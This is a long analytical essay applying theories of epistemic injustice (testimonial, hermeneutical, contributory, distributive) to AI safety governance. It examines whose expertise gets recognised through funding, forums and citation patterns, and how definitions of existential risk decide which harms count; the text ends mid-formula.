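# Epistemic injustice in AI safety: whose expertise and lived experience count in governance

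## What epistemic injustice means and how it applies to AI safety

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. A jury commits one when it disbelieves a truthful witness because of the witness's race. People also suffer one when their society has no words for something they have lived through, so they cannot explain it to anyone who might help. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) set out the version of the idea that most scholars now start from. Writers on law, health care, education and AI have since used it.

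AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI. Critics say that it draws its experts, concepts and evidence from a few rich countries and makes little use of what people in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia have learned from living with the technology. Even if the critics are right, this pattern might not be an injustice, because a field can have good reasons to trust some claims more than others, and no one is entitled to be believed on every subject. Distinguishing injustice from justified distrust requires a more precise definition of epistemic injustice.

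### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants, because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Fricker's main example is from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, an all-white jury tries Tom Robinson, a young black man, for the rape of a white girl, Mayella Ewell. The defence proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident. Under questioning, Robinson says he used to help her with chores because he felt sorry for her. He then loses whatever trust the jury had in him, because a black man in that courtroom is not supposed to pity a white woman. The jury convicts him. On Fricker's reading, the jurors hear the evidence and sincerely fail to believe Robinson, rather than convicting a man they privately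 think is innocent.

Robinson suffers a credibility deficit, meaning that he gets less credibility than he deserves. The cause is identity prejudice, which is prejudice against people for belonging to a social group such as a race, sex or class. A false belief about a group becomes a prejudice when someone keeps it despite clear evidence against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells the case of Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who thinks women are poor at abstract thought. Nothing around him contradicts the belief, so he is mistaken but not irrational. If he still holds it at university, among women who are plainly good at abstract thought, he is prejudiced. A hearer can also be prejudiced without holding any such belief, because stereotypes also work through images and habits. The encyclopedia mentions a feminist who believes in equality and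 still reacts badly to female political candidates.

Fricker does not count every credibility deficit as an epistemic injustice. Suppose an ethicist looks up a stranger online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and so gives little weight to his opinions on a technical debate in ethics. The stranger turns out to be a medical ethicist. Fricker calls this an innocent error. Even if the search was hopelessly careless, the ethicist has not wronged him as a knower, because nothing ethically bad lay behind the mistake.

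Fricker also distinguishes systematic from incidental testimonial injustice. Robinson faced racial prejudice at work, in law and in every other part of his life, so his case is systematic. If a science journal's referees have a dogmatic dislike of one research method, researchers who use it get less credibility than they should. Fricker counts this as testimonial injustice too, but as incidental, because the dislike exposes them to no legal or economic harm elsewhere. The example matters for AI safety, a technical field where disputes about whom to believe often look like disputes about method. A critic who alleges systematic injustice has to show that the dislike of a method goes together with a prejudice about the people who use it.

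Hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice arises before anyone weighs a speaker's word. In the mid-1970s, Carmita Wood worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University, where a professor harassed her. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she could not make an official understand what had happened to her, and she did not get the money. The phrase "sexual harassment" did not yet exist; feminist activists coined it during these events. The professor also lacked the concept but lost nothing by it. Postnatal depression is a similar case. In the late 1960s, Wendy Sanford learned in 45 minutes at a women's discussion group that what she and her husband had considered a personal failing was a condition other women shared.

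For Fricker, a missing concept is an injustice only when the people it harms are hermeneutically marginalised, meaning that they have less say than others in forming the concepts a society or field uses. When nobody can describe a new disease because medicine has not yet named it, the patients are simply unlucky. Men had done most of the naming in working life, which helps explain why the gap fell where it hurt women. Fricker calls this kind of injustice purely structural because no individual commits it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it often makes testimonial injustice worse. A woman who lacks the words for an experience sounds less believable, which gives a doctor or husband who already discounts what women say a further reason to dismiss her.

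### Silence, refusal and unfair shares

Later philosophers found cases that Fricker's two forms describe badly. Several come from Kristie Dotson, whose *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) looks at what hearers owe to speakers. Speakers depend on an audience to take in what they say, and Dotson holds that an audience does them violence when it fails them through "pernicious ignorance", a predictable ignorance that does harm. One of the two ways she describes this silencing people is testimonial quieting, which happens "when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower", as quoted in a Feminist Wire interview with Dotson. Her example is Black women in the United States, whom many audiences do not see as possible sources of knowledge.

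In testimonial smothering, speakers cut their own testimony short because they expect the audience not to take it in. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* applies the idea to patients who have experienced domestic violence and do not tell their clinicians, who might be able to help. Smothering is hard to study because it leaves no rejected testimony. When a public consultation receives no comments from some group, the record doesn't show whether the group had nothing to add or had learned not to bother.

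Often the people concerned already have a good concept and others decline to use it, although Carmita Wood's story suggests that the concept is missing for everybody. Dotson calls this wrong contributory injustice, and Gaile Pohlhaus calls the attitude behind it wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Powerful hearers keep using concepts that do not fit when better ones are available. The reference page *contributory injustice* quotes an example from Pohlhaus. An employer who wants to accommodate workers who bear children may treat maternity leave as a sort of disability leave. The workers get their time off, but the employer still thinks of the normal worker as someone who never gives birth, which is the idea they objected to.

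Distributive epistemic injustice is an unfair distribution of epistemic goods such as education, research funding and recognised expertise. A gifted student with no university within reach suffers it even if everyone she meets believes what she says. In 2007 Fricker separated questions of distribution from testimonial injustice, arguing that credibility is not generally scarce, since believing one person does not stop us from believing another. David Coady and others replied that a focus on prejudice leaves out how knowledge and the means of getting it are distributed. In *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, Mudd and Bobadilla describe how Fricker came to see the distributive approach as a complement to her own and how she argued in 2015 that every citizen should be able to contribute to the common stock of knowledge, up to the level that equal standing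 requires.

Mudd and Bobadilla think this is still too narrow, because it protects people only as givers of knowledge. They argue that people are also wronged when others unfairly leave them ignorant or mistaken about matters that concern them. Giving everyone equal resources is not enough either, because public libraries and internet access do little for people too poor to use them. Mudd and Bobadilla therefore measure justice by what people can actually find out and contribute.

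### Older roots, and knowledge from experience

Fricker named harms that other writers had already described. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) cite Gayatri Spivak, who argued in 1988 that elites presume to speak for the people they disenfranchise. They also cite Patricia Hill Collins, whose Black feminist thought treats the wisdom Black women gain from their lives as knowledge, and dialogue within a community as a way of testing it. Kay and colleagues still build on Fricker, but they report the criticism that she did not fully acknowledge Black feminist scholars, which, if fair, means her work overlooked knowledge in the way her theory describes.

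Collins's point about wisdom gained through living concerns lived experience, which is knowledge gained by undergoing something rather than studying it from outside. In *The Dynamics of Epistemic Injustice* (2025), Amandine Catala tries to explain what such knowledge consists of. According to Garrau's review, *La reconnaissance des savoirs marginaux*, Catala objects to equating knowledge with statements. People also know how to ride a bicycle, how to behave in particular company, and what chronic pain or depression is like. Groups whose knowledge others rank low hold a disproportionate share of these kinds of knowledge, which are hard to convey in a written submission.

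It also has limits, as a case from Kay and colleagues shows. In 2013 the city council of Flint, Michigan, decided to draw the city's water from the polluted Flint River. Residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage, and officials repeatedly dismissed them. Kay and colleagues rightly class this as testimonial injustice, since the residents were telling the truth about a hazard they met every day. The residents knew something was wrong with the water, but it took academic researchers to find the lead. A good inquiry would have used the complaints to decide where to take samples.

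### From philosophy to AI

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) gathers these concepts and some others into one scheme. In its general definition, something is an epistemic injustice if it entails a wrong to someone in their capacity as a knower. This covers everything above, but people can still disagree about what wrongs a knower. The subclasses specify these wrongs more narrowly. Besides testimonial, hermeneutical and contributory injustice, they include participatory injustice, which bars someone from a practice of inquiry, and the invalidation of epistemic labour. Mollema's example of the last is workers in the Global South who label data and correct the outputs of AI models. These workers get no credit for their judgements, which are essential to the finished system.

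Two distinctions apply to all the subclasses. An injustice is interpersonal if it takes place between two individuals and systemic if it takes place between classes of people. It is incidental if it happens once and structural if it recurs as part of how a society is organised. In Mollema's example of an injustice that is both interpersonal and incidental, one housemate has done the dishes and can show it, but the other refuses to believe her because "she never cleans up". Mollema's "systemic", which means only that the parties are groups, is easy to confuse with Fricker's "systematic", which describes an injustice that follows its victim from one area of life to another.

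Most of the AI entries in the taxonomy concern what AI systems do to the people who use them. Mollema's own addition, generative hermeneutical erasure, is the gradual loss of a culture's concepts as people come to rely on language models that explain everything in Western terms. Mollema's example is the Akan people of West Africa, who call what gives life to the body *okra* and a spiritual inheritance from the father *ntoro*. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children, and reports that such questions get no answer in Akan terms. This shows how one chatbot answers by default, but not that Akan speakers are losing these concepts, which is the harm "erasure" refers to.

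Harm done by AI systems differs from exclusion from the institutions that study and govern them. Mollema lists the exclusion of the Global South from global AI governance among the sources of epistemic injustice, but the categories come from work on AI in general. Applying them to AI safety as a research field is a new use of the concept and needs its own argument.

### Safety, existential risk, superintelligence and the Global South

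AI safety in the narrow sense is the study of whether highly capable systems will pursue the goals their developers intended, whether people could correct or stop them, and how much they would help someone who wanted to build a weapon. In the broad sense it also covers ordinary systems already in use, such as software that wrongly cuts off a family's welfare payments. People in the field disagree about which sense is right, and the choice affects whose knowledge looks relevant. Model risk, which comes from what a system can do, also differs from deployment risk, which comes from how institutions use it in a given place. A tester can learn a good deal about model risk in a laboratory anywhere, but deployment risk is harder to judge from a distance.

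An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. No one has lived through such an event, and arguments about it rest on forecasts, theory and tests of present systems. This is a reason to be cautious about treating lived experience as evidence on the subject. It is less clear how cautious to be, because communities that went through conquest or the collapse of a state may know things about how people lose control of their future that a forecaster would miss.

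Superintelligence preparedness is advance work on the political, social and technical consequences of AI that far exceeds human ability. It includes plans for who would control such systems and how people would live if their labour lost its value. Nobody has a long record of success in this work, so audiences have few results to judge a speaker by and rely instead on reputation, institution and manner. Fricker argues that hearers need stereotypes of some kind to judge credibility quickly. Prejudiced ones have more influence when there are few results to check.

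The Global South comprises the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and Oceania, many of them formerly colonised. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", since most of the world's people live there. A common objection is that the term groups very different countries together, such as India, with more than a billion people and a large software industry, and Tuvalu, with around ten thousand people. Differences within a country can be as great. For example, a software founder in Lagos may have more in common with one in London than with a Nigerian farm worker. This is a good objection to speaking of the Global South's knowledge or opinion. It is weaker against claims about a shared position, such as the claim that researchers in most of these countries have little access to the computing power that frontier research needs. The objection also applies to the common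 courtesy of treating scholars from the Global South as experts on their cultures. Mollema cites Pohlhaus on colleagues who expect this expertise, as though one person could represent a whole background and had learned about it without effort.

### Telling injustice from justified doubt

Fricker argues that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A hearer who does this can disbelieve many people without wronging any of them. With the later concepts added, a charge of epistemic injustice has to hold up against three questions.

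1. Was relevant knowledge available?
2. Did the people in charge leave it out or discount it?
3. Was the cause prejudice, unequal participation in making concepts or an unfair distribution of epistemic goods, and not a sound judgement of reliability?

"Knowledge" in the first question has to include experience that nobody has yet put into words, because otherwise the test would exclude Carmita Wood's case. In distributive cases, the injustice may have prevented the knowledge from forming, so the question becomes whether it would have existed under fairer conditions. The third question is the hardest to answer, since institutions rarely record their motives. It helps to check whether the same people accepted a similar claim, with similar support, from someone else.

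An invented case shows how the test works. An AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, appoints twelve advisers to decide which medical chatbot failures it should check for. None of them has lived or worked in the Global South. Halima, a nurse in northern Nigeria, has a notebook recording forty times a chatbot gave her patients wrong doses in Hausa.

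The panel's make-up does not yet prove epistemic injustice. If the panel's job were to secure the institute's servers, the notebook would be irrelevant and the charge would fail at the first question. But the notebook is relevant to the panel's actual job. Suppose Halima sends it in and the reviewers set it aside, so that the answer to the second question is also yes. They do so because she did not record what the patients typed or which version of the model answered, and nobody can reproduce the errors. They set aside a notebook from a clinic in Leeds for the same reason. This is a sound judgement of reliability. The entries may all be true, and the institute would be wise to ask Halima for more detail, but the reviewers have done her no epistemic injustice.

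Small changes to the story change what kind of injustice, if any, took place. If the reviewers accepted the Leeds notebook with the same gaps, there is serious reason to suspect prejudice, though they might have known from earlier work that the Leeds clinic was accurate. If the institute's form has no heading for errors in Hausa, and nobody in Halima's position had a say in the headings, the problem is hermeneutical marginalisation. It becomes contributory injustice if she proposes a heading and the staff understand her but refuse. If she never sends the notebook because the institute ignored her last three letters, she has smothered her own testimony. And if her records are poor because her clinic could afford neither training nor software, the reviewers may be judging them correctly, and the injustice is in how resources were distributed earlier.

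The test's weak point is the idea of a sound judgement. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that Fricker's rule of matching credibility to evidence cannot rule out every testimonial injustice, and describes two kinds, distributive and normative, that it does not prevent. In the invented case, one source of trouble is the evidence itself. If the institute has spent ten years paying for studies in Leeds and none in Nigeria, all its evidence about who is reliable comes from Leeds, and a reviewer who follows that evidence will go on trusting Leeds. The reviewer's judgement may be sound, but someone still has to ask how the institute got its evidence.

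## How people come to be recognised as experts on AI risk

Most sciences have degrees, posts and journals that help outsiders see who the experts are. AI risk had few of these when large donors first took an interest. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who chose grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the dangers of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) quote these remarks in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a study of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Effective altruist donors pay for much of AI safety, and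 with no established field to consult, they largely decided for themselves whom to trust.

Degrees mattered less than one might expect. One person interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues said of the movement's leading advocates that "everybody is self-taught", and pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had dropped out of high school. The common complaint that experts listen only to people with the right diploma therefore does not fit this field well. But self-taught people still had to get the attention of donors, who had a narrow social circle. In survey results reported in the same paper, effective altruists were mostly young, white and male, living in the United States or Britain, and a fifth were at one of the world's top 20 universities.

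### Getting in and getting funded

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community recruits. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked. Ahmed says in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began with the grantees of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the now disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

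Ahmed describes a fairly regular path. Students of computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and start following the blogs. They look for jobs on 80,000 Hours, a careers site for causes that effective altruists favour. Campus groups, fellowships and boot camps then introduce them to people who can vouch for them.

Forecasting and prize competitions seem to depend less on personal connections, since forecasters are scored on their predictions and competitions can take entries from anywhere. But sponsors still choose the questions and the judges, and a good record of predicting elections a year ahead is weak evidence of insight into the risk of human extinction.

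*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography, a close description of how a group lives and works. It highlights the study's observations that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy. An ethnography of this kind is good evidence of how people acquire standing but not of how often outsiders fail to, because researchers who start from a list of grantees meet few of the people who received no funding. Ahmed is also an open critic who regards much of the field's public success as hype, though Overthink records Ahmed calling most of the interviewees "very earnest". The study is about epistemic culture, so using it to support a claim of epistemic injustice requires further argument.

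According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme now admits nearly as small a share of applicants as Harvard. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told the magazine that it is much easier to take on someone familiar. When a stranger applies, Altair's reaction is "Well, now I have to vet you."

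Altair can favour applicants who already know the people hiring without being prejudiced against anyone, because checking a stranger's work takes hours and asking a friend about an applicant takes a minute. Transformer finds that the field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so an equally good applicant in Dhaka is more likely to be a stranger. The hypothetical institute that had paid only for studies in Leeds had the same problem.

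Funding also influences who is recognised as an expert. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer, a publication that discloses the foundation as its main funder. A small set of donors with similar views also funds MATS and other training programmes, so one donor's doubts about a person can count against them at several stages.

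Grants also bring in outsiders, but usually those who already hold positions. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some FTX money paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and that they saw it as just another grant. Only someone who already has a teaching post can use a grant of this kind.

### Forums, papers and citations

Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong, a public web forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must gain "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Transformer reports that the moderators do not consider a job in AI alignment sufficient. Applicants don't need a degree or an employer, or have to pay a fee, so anyone with fluent English and free time can try. But existing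 members decide what counts as good work, and unlike journal editors, they don't have to give written reasons.

Some researchers skip academic publication. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they did not submit to the usual conferences. One typical answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Conventional peer review can also keep work out. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that they had collected papers on power in AI that were proving hard to publish. They said earlier reviewers had, in effect, told several authors not to name power. This is the editors' summary of other people's reviews, and some of the papers may also have had ordinary faults. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, drew on 75 interviews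 with technologists and reported a related finding, that some AI ethics work had gained legitimacy by borrowing the authority of automation and numbers.

Most counts of who publishes and who gets cited concern AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues analysed nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications from 1960 to 2024. According to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025), an announcement from the scholarship programme that supports Safir, 44 of the 50 leading institutions are in Europe and North America, four are in Australia and two are in Asia. None are in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa.

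In *Distributive Epistemic Injustice in AI Ethics*, Safir and colleagues argue that experts in the Global North establish one another's expertise by citing and collaborating with one another. Their ranking of the top 50 institutions supports the narrower claim that some regions have none of the field's main centres. A top-50 list favours regions with a few large, rich universities, so a region with no institution on the list can still produce many papers from small departments.

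*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) found that 48.7% of 692 papers on AI bias had first authors in the United States, while 20 papers had first authors in India. The Gini coefficient for the concentration of papers across countries, which is 0 when every country produces the same number and 1 when a single country produces them all, was 0.78. That figure covers only the 52 countries with at least one paper, so including countries with none would raise it. The US share was highest in general fairness research, at 58.3%, and work on medicine or language models takes its definitions and benchmarks from this area.

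Shrestha and colleagues see signs of the Matthew effect, in which recognition goes to those who already have it. Most collaboration is between the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, which fits this idea. Citations fit it less well. The median Canadian paper had 21 citations and the median American one 13, and among the 11 countries with at least ten papers, output and median citations were not significantly linked. China and India had the lowest medians of the ten most productive countries. Citing authors may be overlooking good work from both countries, or the papers may be newer or less useful, and citation counts alone don't show which. The databases also over-represent English-language work and Northern publishers. Shrestha and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of the gap, though they doubt wider coverage would reverse it.

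In *Connected, but on whose terms?*, Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares (2026) traced international co-authorship in AI research as a whole across 185 countries from 2015 to 2024. Participation spread considerably, with India's activity rising sharply, Saudi Arabia joining the leading countries and Singapore becoming a gateway for South-East Asia. They call the result "hierarchical integration", because more countries now belong to a common research system but the conditions for benefiting from it remain unequal. They would judge a collaboration by whether it leaves local researchers with lasting institutions, a choice of partners and a say in what to study, none of which co-authorship guarantees.

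### Can standing in ethics carry over to safety?

None of these three counts measures AI safety. They would still be evidence about it if people moved freely between AI ethics and AI safety, so that an expert on biased welfare software in Brazil could gain a hearing on AI risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the two fields are. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They labelled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. They classified authors by adding up the scores of their papers.

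Their main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join two safety authors or two ethics authors, which they use as a measure of homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. If authors in two groups of similar size chose partners at random, the share would be around 50%. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed, so it is hard to see how that many links could join two unmixed authors of the same kind.

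Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links stay within safety, 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within ethics, and 83.1% of all links stay within a group. The first two figures imply that for every link between the groups, there are about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics. That means 4.91 of every 5.91 links stay within a group, which matches the reported 83.1% if every link is one of these three kinds, with no separate kind for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left mixed authors out of the calculation or to have assigned each of them to one group.

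If the analysis left out mixed authors, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the authors with two or more papers. If it assigned them to a side, many of the "safety" authors have also written on ethics. Both readings are weaker than Roytburg and Miller's interpretation that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. The 51% overstates the overlap, since one stray keyword in a long career is enough to classify an author as mixed. Authors do tend to collaborate within their own side, but many have also done at least some work on the other.

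The links between AI safety and AI ethics are fragile, because 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. An ethics researcher who hopes to be heard in safety therefore depends on a few go-betweens. Meanwhile, safety has grown fast, from 34 accepted papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 at the venues that *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers.

### Where AI safety research comes from

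Figures specific to AI safety are harder to find. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles on the subject by the country of their authors' organisations. Between 2019 and 2024, 11,829 articles (21% of the total) had at least one author in the United States, compared with 6,772 (12%) in China and 2,588 (5%) in Germany. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. These counts are far larger than the conference counts above, so the Observatory evidently counts much more broadly. Some articles also lack information on where their authors work, so the remaining share does not all belong to other countries.

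Citations show recognition more clearly. Two of the Observatory's reports, *The state of global AI safety research* and *The state of global AI research*, give the share of each year's most-cited 10% of articles that have authors from each place.

| Authors from | Top-cited AI safety articles | Top-cited articles in all AI research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 36% |
| China | 20% | 31% |
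| Europe | 15% | 19% |

American authors are much more prominent in AI safety research than in AI research generally. Europe's and China's shares are both lower in safety, so the field tilts towards the United States rather than the Global North as a whole. A later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports that American authors lost a couple of percentage points relative to Europeans, but the Observatory considers this change small enough to be noise.

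There is less evidence about staff and money. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to find every organisation in the field and estimate its headcount and spending, mostly from public information. The author did the work for MATS, which was expected to publish the results in a formal report. The field's people and money very plausibly cluster around London and San Francisco, but the evidence for this is mainly descriptions by people who know the field.

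### From researcher to adviser

Governments that want advice on AI risk tend to look for people who already have a reputation, so the earlier steps in gaining recognition do much to determine who they choose. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where the testing organisation METR began. When Transformer wrote about the field, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government could easily defend such an appointment on merit, but hardly anybody working far from the leading companies could have built the record that justifies it.

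Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in the US Congress. International bodies draw on an only slightly wider range of countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts eleven members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, only two of them from the Global South, Kenya and Singapore. Singapore is among the richest countries, so a stricter count would leave only Kenya.

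### A critical paper and its reception

People who have gained standing may worry about losing it. At the end of 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two early-career researchers from inside the community, published a paper criticising the methods of existential risk research. Cremer described what happened in a forum post, *Democratising Risk*. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish at all. Some people tried to stop the paper, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars said in private that they could lose their grants for criticising the movement's central figures, though Cremer wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted". Other members thanked the pair privately and asked not to be named.

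Several funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help pay for more critical work. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, another grant-maker, said it wanted to fund critiques. A less friendly commenter blamed the paper, which they thought tried to cover too much and asserted things it should have argued for, and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". The post reports fears about funding but does not mention any withdrawn grants.

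The episode fits Dotson's concept of testimonial smothering imperfectly, and Cremer does not use the term. The two authors did speak, so the people who may have smothered their own testimony are those who agreed and kept quiet. Dotson's speakers hold back because they expect their audience not to understand them, whereas these people feared that funders would understand and take offence. That is closer to an ordinary fear for one's job, and nothing in the post suggests that the critics faced prejudice because of who they were.

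The replies do not settle the matter either, because grantees who fear punishment may stay silent even if their funder would never punish a critic. These critics were insiders, with mentors to lose and well-known people ready to answer them in public. A researcher in Kampala whose whole salary comes from one foreign grant has more at stake and fewer people to ask whether the fear is justified.

### Whether capacity explains the pattern

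A sceptic can accept every count above and still deny that prejudice played any part. Research needs money, computing power and trained people, and some countries have far more of them than others. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which is out of reach even for rich universities.

A region may be absent from AI safety for reasons that affect all of its science, and this explanation is strongest for sub-Saharan Africa. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) compares how many scientific works using AI each country produces relative to its population. In the physical sciences and engineering, high rates have spread to virtually every region except sub-Saharan Africa. The donors and forum moderators of AI safety have no influence over whether chemists in Zambia use machine learning, so these wider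 reasons probably account for a large part of the region's absence from AI safety.

Access to computing power does not fully explain who comes to be recognised as an expert on AI risk. China has the researchers and the computers, but its share of top-cited work is a third lower in safety than in AI as a whole. Computing power also cannot explain who gains standing on forums, in forecasting or in prize competitions, three of the activities that Ahmed and colleagues studied. These require little equipment beyond a laptop, but they do require spare time, good English and some idea of what the community values.

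A charge of testimonial injustice in the choice of AI safety experts is plausible in places, but none of this evidence establishes prejudice. Chinese researchers may simply prefer other subjects, and the Observatory finds that they focus more on robotics and computer vision. It also searches only articles with English titles or abstracts. None of the studies above tested for prejudice directly, for example by sending funders the same proposal under names and affiliations from different countries and comparing the answers.

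The charge of distributive epistemic injustice does not depend on such a test, because a distribution can be unfair without anyone being prejudiced. Even if every funder judged every application perfectly, an applicant in Malawi who has had no mentor, no paid research time and no access to good models would tend to send in a weaker proposal and would deserve to lose under the funders' rules. As with Halima's poor records, any injustice happened earlier. The capacity explanation therefore does not rebut the charge, because it describes how the unequal distribution came about.

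Mudd and Bobadilla distinguish internal capabilities from combined ones. In the usual sense of these terms, an internal capability is something a person has learned to do, and a combined capability is something the person can actually do in their circumstances. A well-trained safety researcher in Nairobi with no computing budget and nobody to read her drafts has the internal capability but not the combined one, so another scholarship would not help her much.

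Inequality alone does not make a distribution unjust. Landlocked countries train few oceanographers, and no one considers that an injustice. The charge of distributive injustice needs a further premise, such as that people whom a technology endangers have a claim to take part in studying it. Anyone who describes AI as a danger to all of humanity will find this premise hard to reject. A donor can still reply that governments and universities should meet that claim, and that if superintelligence may be only a few years away, the money should go to whoever can use it soonest. This is a serious reply for experiments on the largest models. It is much weaker for work that costs little, and weaker still where a researcher in the Global South would do the job better, as Halima would in checking a chatbot's medical advice in Hausa.

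## How definitions of safety and existential risk decide which harms count

Halima's notebook of wrong doses in Hausa can help an AI safety institute only if the institute regards such errors as a safety problem. Lawmakers and researchers have used the word "safety" in different ways. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination and bias as safety matters. California's bill SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or great financial damage. Software that wrongly stops a family's welfare payments could fall well short of the Blueprint's principles and still fall outside the bill's scope.

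Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different communities can share without agreeing on a definition. This helps them cooperate, but eventually someone has to decide what to test and fund, and the definition they use determines which harms get researchers and money. People who know about other harms find that their knowledge isn't needed. The definition of existential risk has been influential in this way.

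### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk's scope is personal, local or global. A risk is endurable if its victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. This gives six categories, shown here with Bostrom's examples.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
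| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes outcomes in which people survive but their development permanently stops far short of what they could have become.

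Suppose a government uses software to run its welfare payments and offers no way to appeal. The software wrongly cuts off 200,000 families. Most of them go hungry for a while and recover, so the harm is endurable for them, but it is terminal for a child who dies. Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes this harm because it is local, confined to one country, and would still exclude it if the software cut off twenty million families. By Bostrom's own account, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk either, nor is a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years.

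The welfare system could meet the definition if every state adopted something like it and nobody could ever get rid of it, because that might permanently curtail humanity's potential. A researcher who uses the definition therefore has a reason to look for signs of a worldwide and permanent system, but much less reason to ask the 200,000 families what happened to them.

Bostrom has a practical argument for keeping the category separate. People have learned to manage wars, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn from extinction that way. This is a good argument for studying extinction with special methods. Bostrom also ranks the categories, writing that even the worst past catastrophes are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The examples include both world wars, AIDS and the gas leak at Bhopal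 in India. Bostrom adds that an endurable risk can still be very serious. Someone could accept the argument about trial and error and still reject the ranking.

### Counting vulnerability and exposure

Researchers on natural disasters have long known that the size of an earthquake does not determine how many people it kills. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, bring this idea to existential risk with a formula:

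Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

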